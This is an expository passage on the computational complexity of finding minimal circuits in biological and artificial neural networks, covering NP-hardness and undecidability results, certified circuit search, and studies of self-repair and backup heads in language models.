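ACDC removes one connection at a time, and Gao and colleagues trained masks to find their small circuits. Both methods return a working circuit, but neither guarantees that no smaller circuit would work. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, can show whether any fast method could give that guarantee.

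### Sufficient circuits and vital sets

Suppose that input from either neuron *A* or neuron *B* is enough to make neuron *C* fire, and that an animal flinches whenever *C* fires. Three sets of neurons are sufficient circuits for the flinch: {*A*, *C*}, {*B*, *C*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*}. The two pairs are minimal, because neither works if it loses a neuron. They are also minimum, because no single neuron is sufficient.

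A vital set contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit. Silencing a vital set always stops the flinch, since the neurons that remain can't include a complete sufficient circuit. {*C*} is vital because every sufficient circuit contains *C*, and {*A*, *B*} is vital because every sufficient circuit contains *A* or *B*. Both sets are minimal, but only {*C*} is the minimum.

Anyone who knows all the minimal vital sets can work out the minimal sufficient circuits. A sufficient circuit must contain at least one neuron from each vital set, so if the minimal vital sets are {*C*} and {*A*, *B*}, it must contain *C* and either *A* or *B*. The same reasoning leads from the sufficient circuits back to the vital sets.

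A lesion that abolishes a behaviour does not prove that the silenced neurons form a vital set. We can see this by adding a neuron *E* that constantly inhibits *C*, and a neuron *D* that silences *E* when the animal is startled. If an experimenter silences *D*, *E* blocks *C* and the animal no longer flinches. But *A* and *C* still produce the flinch when everything else is silent, including *E*, so {*A*, *C*} is a sufficient circuit without *D*. The experimenter has shown only the weaker claim that the flinch depends on *D* while the rest of the brain is intact. The distinction matters in practice because brains contain many neurons that inhibit other inhibitory neurons.

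### Counting the experiments

An experimenter can test all eight subsets of three neurons, but the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of electronic maps. The number of possible routes between two places can grow exponentially with the number of junctions, yet a standard method finds the shortest route in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of junctions.

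Ramaswamy asks whether a similar shortcut exists for brains, under conditions that favor the experimenter. One animal performs one task in one fixed state, and each trial clearly succeeds or fails. The experimenter knows the full wiring diagram and can record, stimulate or silence any neurons. Ramaswamy poses six questions that a comprehensive understanding of the circuit should make easy to answer. The first three are to find a sufficient circuit with *k* neurons, a minimal one with *k* neurons, and a minimum one. The other three are to list every neuron that is vital on its own, count the minimal vital sets with *k* neurons, and find one of those sets.

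To show that these questions are hard, Ramaswamy encodes a well-known puzzle called CLIQUE in a brain. Given a list of which guests at a party know each other, the puzzle is to determine whether some group of *k* guests all know one another. No known method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of guests, such as its square or cube. CLIQUE is NP-complete, which means that a method this fast would yield fast methods for hundreds of other problems that have resisted decades of work. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

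In Ramaswamy's construction, each guest becomes a neuron, and two neurons excite each other if their guests know each other. A sensory neuron makes all the guest neurons fire once. Each fires a second time only if at least *k* − 1 of the neurons connected to it fired the first time. The motor neuron fires if all the guest neurons fire together, or if it receives two successive volleys of *k* spikes. The intact circuit therefore always produces the behaviour.

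If we silence all but *k* of the guest neurons, the remaining *k* all fire the first time, but they all fire again only if each is connected to the other *k* − 1, meaning the *k* guests all know one another. A sufficient circuit of *k* + 2 neurons, including the sensory and motor neurons, therefore exists exactly when the party has such a group. Anyone who could always find a sufficient circuit of a given size in a few experiments could solve CLIQUE by running those experiments on a computer simulation of the full circuit.

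Ramaswamy gives constructions for the other questions too. He concludes that, unless P = NP, any general method for answering any of the six needs exponentially many experiments in the worst case. Strictly, P ≠ NP rules out only methods whose running time grows no faster than a power of the number of neurons, *n*. It takes a stronger assumption to rule out a running time such as *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, which grows faster than any power but more slowly than an exponential. The difference hardly matters for a brain, because with a million neurons this function is already about 10¹²⁰.

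The constructed circuits don't look much like brains. All their guest neurons are excitatory, almost all connections between them run both ways, and the circuits can contain large groups in which every neuron connects to every other. Ramaswamy shows that adding inhibitory neurons, one-way connections and small relay circuits can remove these features without making the problem easier. He also shows that the problem can still be hard when a circuit is made of separate modules, although other researchers had hoped modularity would reduce the number of combinations.

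He then estimates how many experiments anyone could do. In most of the species he considers, an animal that took part in one experiment every second from birth to death would still have more neurons than experiments. An 80-year human life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so there would not be time to silence each neuron once, even at ten experiments a second. The worm lives for two or three weeks, or about 1.5 million seconds. That would be long enough to silence each of its 45,000 or so pairs of neurons, but not each of its 4.5 million triples.

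This comparison assumes that all the experiments use a single animal. Ramaswamy makes this assumption because circuits are thought to vary between members of a species. Researchers can copy an artificial network and test thousands of copies at once, so an animal's lifespan doesn't limit their experiments, but the exponential growth still applies.

### The same problems in artificial networks

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied standalone multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which signals never loop back. Language models contain MLPs, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits made up of individual neurons in those models.

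Each problem has two versions. In the local version, the circuit must work on inputs the researcher specifies, and in the global version it must work on every possible input. The local version is often NP-complete, so solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, we can check a proposed sufficient circuit by running it on the specified inputs and comparing its outputs with the network's. This check doesn't work for the global version, because a network with 100 on/off input units has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a circuit that agrees with the network on a million of them may still fail on others.

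Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the two outputs agree?" Complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, called Σ₂ᵖ-complete, are harder than NP-complete problems. A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

| Problem | What the researcher has to find | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|---|
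| Sufficient circuit | A limited number of neurons that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | A limited number of neurons whose silencing changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping | A limited number of neurons that change the output when held at a set value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | A limited number of neurons whose activations, copied from another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
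| Necessary circuit | A limited number of neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

The distinction between the versions matters in practice because researchers can translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that meet a list of conditions. Programmers have spent decades improving software for satisfiability, and it often solves large cases quickly, even though no known method solves all cases quickly. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using this software for the local problems.

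They also think the gap between the local and global versions partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data fail elsewhere, as the circuits for indirect objects did on sentences with three people. The gap does suggest that global faithfulness is harder to achieve. But even if both versions were easy, a circuit chosen for its performance on a few inputs could fail on inputs nobody had tested.

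Adolfi and colleagues show that shallow networks can also be hard to analyse, using their own version of CLIQUE, which needs only four layers. For a party of five guests with six acquainted pairs, the network has one input neuron, five guest neurons, six pair neurons and one output neuron. A pair neuron fires only if both its guest neurons do, and the output neuron fires if at least three pair neurons do. If three guests all know one another, a circuit of eight neurons is sufficient: the input, the three guests, their three pairs and the output. Otherwise any three pairs involve at least four guests, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons. With hundreds of guests and larger groups, the network still has four layers, but finding the smallest circuit becomes as hard as CLIQUE.

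Even a circuit close to the smallest can be hard to find. For all five problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard conjectures, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. They also rule out fast methods that are correct in all but a few cases, and fast randomized methods that are very likely to be correct. These results do not cover guarantees with a fixed factor, such as a circuit that is never more than twice the smallest size.

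The necessary circuit is what we have been calling a vital set, but Adolfi and colleagues describe it in two ways that don't match. Their diagram of circuit types shows it as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. Their formal problem defines it as any small enough set that overlaps every sufficient circuit. In the flinch circuit, the minimal sufficient circuits share only *C*, but {*A*, *B*} also meets the formal definition. In the earlier toy network, where {*P*, *Q*} and {*R*} are each sufficient, no node is shared, but {*P*, *R*} overlaps both. The complexity results concern the formal version, which is also more useful for abolishing a behaviour that has several routes, provided that the output neuron is excluded. Otherwise the output neuron alone would always meet the definition, because every sufficient circuit contains it.

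The proof for necessary circuits uses another NP-complete problem, HITTING SET, in which we have a list of committees and must choose the fewest people so that every committee includes at least one of them. In the network, each person is a neuron and each committee is a route to the output that works only if all its neurons fire. To stop the output, we must disable at least one neuron on every route. Disabling a neuron shared by many routes can save several interventions, but it is hard to find the best combination of such neurons.

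It is much easier to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. We can run the network on each input and read off the activations, which is a fast calculation. The problem stays easy if we also test whether silencing each of these neurons changes the behaviour, because we test them one at a time, but it becomes hard when we have to find a combination of neurons.

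Even combinations of neurons can be tested if there are few candidates. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a given output would survive the loss of any combination of neurons from a particular set of ten. There are 1,024 combinations, so 1,024 runs are enough, however large the rest of the network is. For the global version of the problem, Adolfi and colleagues can guarantee something similar only if the network also has few input neurons.

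### Settling for one breaking point

Every neuron in a minimal sufficient circuit is a breaking point, meaning the circuit fails without it. Ramaswamy, and later Adolfi and colleagues, studied a less demanding goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point. It may contain any number of neurons that do nothing.

To find one, an experimenter can put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The complete network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some step the behaviour must disappear. A binary search finds such a step without testing them all. With eight neurons, for example, if the behaviour survives without neurons 1 to 4 but not without 1 to 6, the next test is to remove 1 to 5. If the behaviour survives that, {6, 7, 8} is sufficient and neuron 6 is a breaking point. Each test halves the remaining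 range, so Ramaswamy calculates that a brain with 100 billion neurons would need about 37 experiments. Adolfi and colleagues show that the same approach works for patching. Both of their results are for the local versions and leave the global ones open.

The order in which neurons are removed affects how useful the answer is. In the flinch circuit, removing *A* and then *B* leads to {*B*, *C*} with *B* as the breaking point, which is the best possible result. Removing *C* first abolishes the flinch, so the search returns the entire circuit and shows only that *C* matters. Adolfi and colleagues suggest ordering the neurons by their weights or by how sensitive the output is to them, so that those least likely to matter are removed first.

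They also use the idea of quasi-minimal circuits to explain ACDC's mixed record. ACDC is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its circuits can contain idle parts and why its results can change with the order of removal or the threshold.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method must fail on some networks. The proofs construct such networks by building a puzzle into the wiring, and training may never produce anything like them. Brute force is also feasible when the network is small enough. A network of 20 components has about a million subsets, which can all be tested.

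Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. If many circuits can produce the same behaviour, for instance, a search is more likely to find one, though researchers must then choose between competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues believe the evidence so far is against such a structure, because existing methods often disagree and often return unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since a poor result may come from a poor method. Li and Janson, for example, used masks, which are also fast, to find smaller circuits of similar accuracy that ACDC had missed.

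Ramaswamy argues that circuits with more complicated functions should be at least as hard as the simple-looking ones in his proofs. This is plausible but doesn't follow, because a circuit can compute a complicated function in a very regular way. The fast Fourier transform computes a more complicated function than the party network, yet Gurushankar and Grover needed only a few instructions to find where a single change would alter a given group of outputs.

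The results mean that no fast method can be trusted to return the smallest circuit in every network. If a researcher uses such a method on GPT-2, showing that the circuit it returns is the smallest takes further evidence about GPT-2 itself, such as a proof that every smaller circuit fails.

### From the smallest intervention to an undecidable problem

Ablation and patching are the problems in Adolfi and colleagues' study that come closest to the 2021 definition, which requires an agent to identify the fewest interventions that bring a system's behaviour into a target class. The ablation problem allows only silencing, and its target is any output other than the current one. The patching problem targets a particular output and allows only copying activations from another run.

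These restrictions remove two difficulties with the definition. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron computes only once for each input, so a permanent lesion counts as one intervention instead of thousands. Because the researcher can only silence or copy, they can't reach the target by writing a new program into one neuron.

The problems still differ from Gurushankar and Grover's 2021 definition in important ways. In the local versions, the target covers only a list of inputs, whereas the definition requires the right output for every input, though the global versions are closer. Adolfi and colleagues also measure the time it takes to answer one question about one network. The definition sets no limit on running time, so hardness in the sense of P ≠ NP does not rule out meeting it. Gurushankar and Grover's impossibility theorem is stronger in that it holds even with unlimited time.

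They prove it by contradiction, in four steps.

1. If nodes can store any of infinitely many symbols and can compute any function that a computer can, then these systems can do whatever a Turing machine can. Gurushankar and Grover base this on a result by Siegelmann and Sontag about artificial networks whose activations are fractions of unlimited precision. A single number can then hold an entire memory. The digits of 0.10110, for example, can represent a string of five symbols, and there is always room for more digits.
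2. We can treat any input/output behaviour as a way of accepting or rejecting inputs, by calling one possible output "reject" and all the others "accept". A target class then becomes a property of the set of accepted inputs. The theorem applies to nontrivial targets, which some systems satisfy and others don't.
3. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether the set of inputs it accepts has a given nontrivial property.
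4. Suppose that some agent could reverse engineer every such system. Give it a system, and ask the program it produces for the fewest interventions that reach the target. If the system already behaves as required, the correct answer is zero interventions. If it doesn't, the correct answer is at least one intervention or "no solution". Checking whether the answer is zero would therefore decide whether the system already has the target behaviour, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

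Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem, which no program can solve: determining, for every computation, whether it will finish. For any computation *W*, we can write a program that first runs *W* and then accepts its input if the input is an even number. This program accepts the even numbers if *W* finishes, and nothing if *W* runs for ever. A program that could always distinguish these two behaviours could therefore also determine whether *W* finishes.

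The first step needs an infinite alphabet, which real networks don't have. An activation stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, and noise presumably limits how many levels of activity a neuron can reliably distinguish. With a finite alphabet, a system of *n* nodes has a finite number of states. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that this makes their problem decidable and their model of the brain less powerful than a Turing machine. A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice, and a network of 302 on-off nodes, one for each of the worm's neurons, has about 8 × 10⁹⁰ states. The undecidability theorem doesn't address that difficulty.

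The theorem also rules out only a single procedure that works for every system, not the reverse engineering of any particular system. For one system and a finite list of targets, a correct program always exists, even if it is only a table of the right answers, but no mechanical method can produce the right table for every system. The theorem is therefore compatible with the solutions that Gurushankar and Grover give for the grid and the Fourier transform, and with someone solving the reward network.

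A more serious limitation is that the fourth step doesn't depend on how interventions work. The agent fails because it can't always recognise what the system already does before any intervention. A clinician treating addiction doesn't have this difficulty, because the patient's present behaviour is clearly not the target. The clinician has to find which change would help, and the proof doesn't show how hard that is.

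The proof also assumes that the program can make no queries (*Q* = 0). If it can make one, and the oracle accepts an empty set of interventions, the program can use that query to check whether the unchanged system meets the target. By Rice's theorem, it cannot decide this in general without the oracle. When *L* = 0, the only possible answers are "zero interventions" and "no solution", so this one query solves the problem for every system. For larger *L*, the task may well remain impossible, but proving that would take a different argument.

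Gurushankar and Grover defend the theorem by proving that reverse engineering is also undecidable under two other definitions, neither of which involves interventions. One requires an agent to determine whether a given node is ever active, and the other whether a system's output stays within a constant factor of a given function. They take this as evidence that the impossibility isn't an artefact of their original definition. It is equally evidence that the impossibility comes from the systems' unlimited power and has little to do with minimal interventions.

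### Circuits that come with a certificate

Small feedforward networks always finish computing, and researchers can sometimes prove properties of them that no amount of sampling would establish. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines a circuit search with neural network verification, which uses software to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region.

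Such proofs often work by tracking ranges. If a neuron computes 2*x* − 3*y*, and both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, its value lies between −3 and 2. A verifier can carry these ranges through all the layers to bound the output without running the network on any particular input. The bounds may be wider than necessary, so a verifier can fail to prove a true claim. But the claims it does prove hold for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

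Hadad and colleagues certify two properties of circuits, one of which is input robustness. A circuit is input-robust if its output, computed with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values, stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input close to the given ones. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and have the verifier bound the difference between the outputs.

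A circuit is patching-robust if it still gives nearly the right output when the activations outside it are replaced with those the full network produces on a different input, which can be any input in a chosen region. This resembles resample ablation, except that it covers every replacement input in the region instead of a random sample.

The search starts with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves it out if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit. Whether the result is minimal depends on monotonicity, the property that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The flinch circuit with the inhibitory neuron *E* lacks this property, because {*A*, *C*} is faithful but {*A*, *C*, *E*} isn't.

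Without monotonicity, a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. In one of their examples, the output is the XOR of several nodes and always equals the input *x*₂. One node carries *x*₂ and two others both carry *x*₁. The three together give the right output because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing any one node makes the output wrong, so a search that removes one node at a time stops there. But removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves the *x*₂ node, which is sufficient on its own.

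With monotonicity, a single pass through the components always ends with a circuit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when they certify both properties together and two conditions are met. The region of replacement inputs must include the region of ordinary inputs, and any mixture of activations from two inputs in the larger region must also be one that some input there could produce. Intuitively, a circuit that works whatever the other parts do within their possible range will still work when one of those parts computes its normal output. The condition on mixtures is hard to meet because the parts of a network usually vary together.

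A minimal circuit still may not be the smallest one. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use the relation between sufficient circuits and vital sets (which they call blocking sets). They test all single components, then all pairs and so on, and record the vital ones. Another program then finds the smallest set that shares at least one component with every vital set recorded so far. This is the HITTING SET problem again, but existing software often solves it quickly.

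In the flinch circuit, testing single neurons reveals only {*C*}, so the smallest overlapping set is {*C*} itself, which isn't sufficient. Testing pairs adds {*A*, *B*}, and the smallest overlapping sets become {*A*, *C*} and {*B*, *C*}, both of which are sufficient. At each stage, no sufficient circuit can be smaller than the smallest overlapping set, so if that set is sufficient, it must be a minimum circuit. Finding such a set provides the network-specific proof needed to claim that a circuit is the smallest.

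They tested the methods on small image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and pictures from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit classifiers, but in the others they were filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in the image. The table compares an ordinary search, which checks each circuit on sampled inputs, with the certified search for input-robust circuits. The figures are averages over 100 batches of images, with one circuit per batch.

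| Images | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits were necessarily robust, since the search keeps only circuits that pass the verifier. More than half of the ordinary circuits failed on some input near the images the researchers had used to find them. The certified circuits were only 2 to 26 per cent larger than the ordinary ones, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

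The results for patching were similar. Depending on the dataset, between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages as stand-in values stayed faithful over the full range of replacement activations. Certified circuits were about the same size, and slightly smaller for the digits, at 17 neurons against 19 or 20. Searches took between 3 and 90 minutes on average.

Hadad and colleagues also compared their search methods while requiring both guarantees. The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit was the fastest but returned the largest circuits. Removing components one at a time took longer and gave smaller circuits. The method based on blocking sets was the slowest, and they limited it to sets of at most three components. Even with that limit, it gave a lower bound on circuit size that some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched. On those networks, the simple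 search had therefore found a minimum circuit, despite the worst-case results.

The certificates cover only small changes to the given images, so they fall between the local and global versions that Adolfi and colleagues distinguish. A circuit certified for one batch of traffic signs may not work for a sign in a different photograph. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

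## Redundancy and compensation

Even a certified minimum circuit can leave out parts that matter. In the flinch example, no sufficient circuit is smaller than {*A*, *C*}, but silencing *A* doesn't stop the flinch, because *B* also drives *C*. Silencing *B* alone changes nothing either, so each neuron looks useless when tested by itself, although the animal can't flinch without at least one of them. Biologists call this degeneracy when the interchangeable parts differ in structure, as they would if *A* carried signals from the skin and *B* from the ear.

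### Parallel routes, backups and slow recovery

The flinch may persist or return after the loss of *A* for several reasons. If *A* and *B* both fire at every puff of air, they are parallel routes, and *B* keeps firing as before. If *A* normally inhibits *B*, *B* is a backup that stays silent while *A* works and fires as soon as *A* fails. Or *B*'s connection to *C* may at first be too weak to make *C* fire, in which case the flinch disappears with *A* and returns only if that connection strengthens over the following days or weeks.

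Testing immediately after the silencing reveals slow recovery, because the flinch is missing at first. The same test can't distinguish a backup from a parallel route, because the flinch persists with either. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to record from *B* before and after silencing *A*. *B* fires faster after the silencing if it is a backup, and at the same rate if it is a parallel route.

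Brains can compensate in all these ways, but a trained network with fixed weights can have only parallel routes and backups. When an ablation changes what a later head receives, that head's output can change within the same run, but nothing carries over to the next run. Slow recovery requires lasting changes in connection strength or in how easily neurons fire, which in an artificial network means changing the weights. Researchers could train the ablated network further, but they would then be studying a different network.

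### Movement and touch without cortex

In the earlier study, *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (2015), Kawai and colleagues trained rats to press a lever with precise timing, a skill that needed no fine control of the paws. Trained rats that then lost their motor cortex performed the skill as before on the first day of testing after the operation. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned the precise sequence. Kawai and colleagues suggest that deeper brain circuits learn the skill from the motor cortex and can then carry it out alone.

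Otchy and colleagues showed that sudden silencing disrupts the same skill, so the deeper circuits could neither fully support it in parallel nor take over instantly. They seem to have needed time to adjust, though not practice.

Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, found a recovery that did depend on practice. They trained mice to feel for an object with their whiskers and press a lever for water when they detected it. The barrel cortex is the area of cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Silencing it with light or destroying it made the mice worse at the task, partly because they also moved their whiskers less well. But the mice with lesions had fully recovered by the next session, helped by an early return to the task. Mice that lost the area before training learned the task normally, so the barrel cortex, unlike the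 rats' motor cortex, wasn't needed even for learning.

Ramaswamy cites a motor task and a whisker task like these as evidence that sufficient circuits can exclude areas once thought crucial. But his definition applies to a brain in one fixed state, and in both tasks suddenly losing the area impaired performance. The lesions therefore show only that the rest of the brain could perform the tasks once it had changed.

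### The Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers (the heads that write the indirect object) in GPT-2 small, other heads began to do the same job. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training method that randomly silences parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without any one part.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They tested it on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than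 the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

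A toy example based on theirs shows that, of these responses, only self-repair resembles a backup. Suppose an early part normally adds 5 to an answer. In a network with self-repair, a later part adds nothing while the early part works and adds 5 if it doesn't, so the result is always 5. In a network with erasure, the later part subtracts whatever the early part added, so the result is always 0. Removing the early part doesn't change the result in either network, but the network with erasure never used that part's contribution.

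### Repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on general text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this repair for many late heads across several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct word's logit was higher without the head.

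Part of the repair came from normalization. Before computing its logits, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow, without any other component taking over the head's work. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the change in size boosts the rest by 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

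The stand-in value matters here too. For the words where one head in a small model contributed most, the boost occurred about 91 per cent of the time when researchers resampled the head's output, and every time when they set it to zero.

They also traced the erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the words examined. A fixed list of a head's backups would therefore be hard to draw up.

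To explain why a model would have backups that it never needs in normal use, Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal never comes and a later head does the job. To support this, they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. But other heads don't seem to compensate when the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are removed, so the explanation can't cover every head.

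### Finding a backup

Ablating one part at a time can miss both a part and its backup, so one approach is to remove the part first and then test everything else again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did this with the three name movers in GPT-2 small and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond, the difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

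Their method ranks each head by how much more its removal matters after the name movers have been removed. If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94 per cent of the time. The best of the ranking methods that examined only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time. The ranking needs only two extra runs per head on each prompt, because it doesn't test combinations of the remaining heads.

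Gong and colleagues also prove that methods which measure each part separately in the intact model must sometimes fail. If *A* completely silences *B* in the flinch circuit, *B* has no activity and no effect until *A* is lost. Measuring *B* alone in the intact animal therefore cannot distinguish it from a neuron that does nothing at all.

However, the researcher must already know what to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the name movers' backups. They also compared their scores with direct measurements of repair in 12 cases beyond the documented backups. The scores and measurements agreed in direction in 11 cases, but the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.12.

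### Does a backup really switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a backup that seems to switch on is usually a steady response that was already there. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the claim made. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

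Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. An activation of 6, halfway between, doesn't indicate which statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues call this a dose of 0. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement, and −1 is its value for the partner. Setting the activation to zero, rather than 6, gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is an exaggerated signal for "false", and 1.5 on the false statement, which is an exaggerated version of the correct signal.

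They then varied the dose and measured what later parts contributed to the verdict. For a part *r* at dose λ, they propose

*E*ᵣ(λ) = *own*ᵣ + *γ*ᵣλ,

where *own*ᵣ is the part's contribution at dose 0 and *γ*ᵣ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 3 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would see opposition turn into support and might conclude that a backup had switched on. But the part has followed the same rule throughout. A real switch would leave its contribution unchanged until the signal fell below some level.

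Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were "counterweights" with a negative *γ*. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This fits some of Gong and colleagues' results. Their backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not dormant, and they contributed more with each name mover removed. Still, a straight line doesn't rule out parts that switch on abruptly. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over about 500 pairs of statements in each model, and if a part switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly. They also selected the parts by whether their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth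 and falsity, and they tested only one task in the four larger models.

If they are right, researchers might be able to predict compensation before removing anything. Later parts responded more strongly when their input weights better matched the main neuron's output weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' proof, which concerns measurements of each part separately, because the match between weights is a property of a pair of parts.

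Corrections are also common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. This tendency developed during training and was stronger when the earlier layer had added more. In such a model, ablating a layer should weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backups, so it can't be the only source of compensation.

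### Sharing out the credit

Silencing parts in many combinations avoids having to guess which to remove first, but it produces a long list of results. Keinan and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, summarise such results with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a network with a set *N* of *n* parts, let *v*(*S*) be its performance when only the parts in *S* work. The credit for part *i* is

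φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of parts that doesn't include *i*. This is the same as starting with everything silenced, restoring the parts one at a time, noting how much each adds when it returns, and averaging over every possible order.

In the flinch circuit, let *v* be 1 if the animal flinches and 0 if it doesn't. Three neurons can return in six orders.

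| Order of return | Neuron that restores the flinch |
|---|---|
| *A*, *B*, *C* | *C* |
| *A*, *C*, *B* | *C* |
| *B*, *A*, *C* | *C* |
| *B*, *C*, *A* | *C* |
| *C*, *A*, *B* | *A* |
| *C*, *B*, *A* | *B* |

*C* gets 4/6 of the credit, and *A* and *B* get 1/6 each. Single lesions would give all the credit to *C*.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) silenced nodes and connections, one at a time and in combination, in a small network that played an arcade game. They found that the single lesions gave biased results and missed important contributions.

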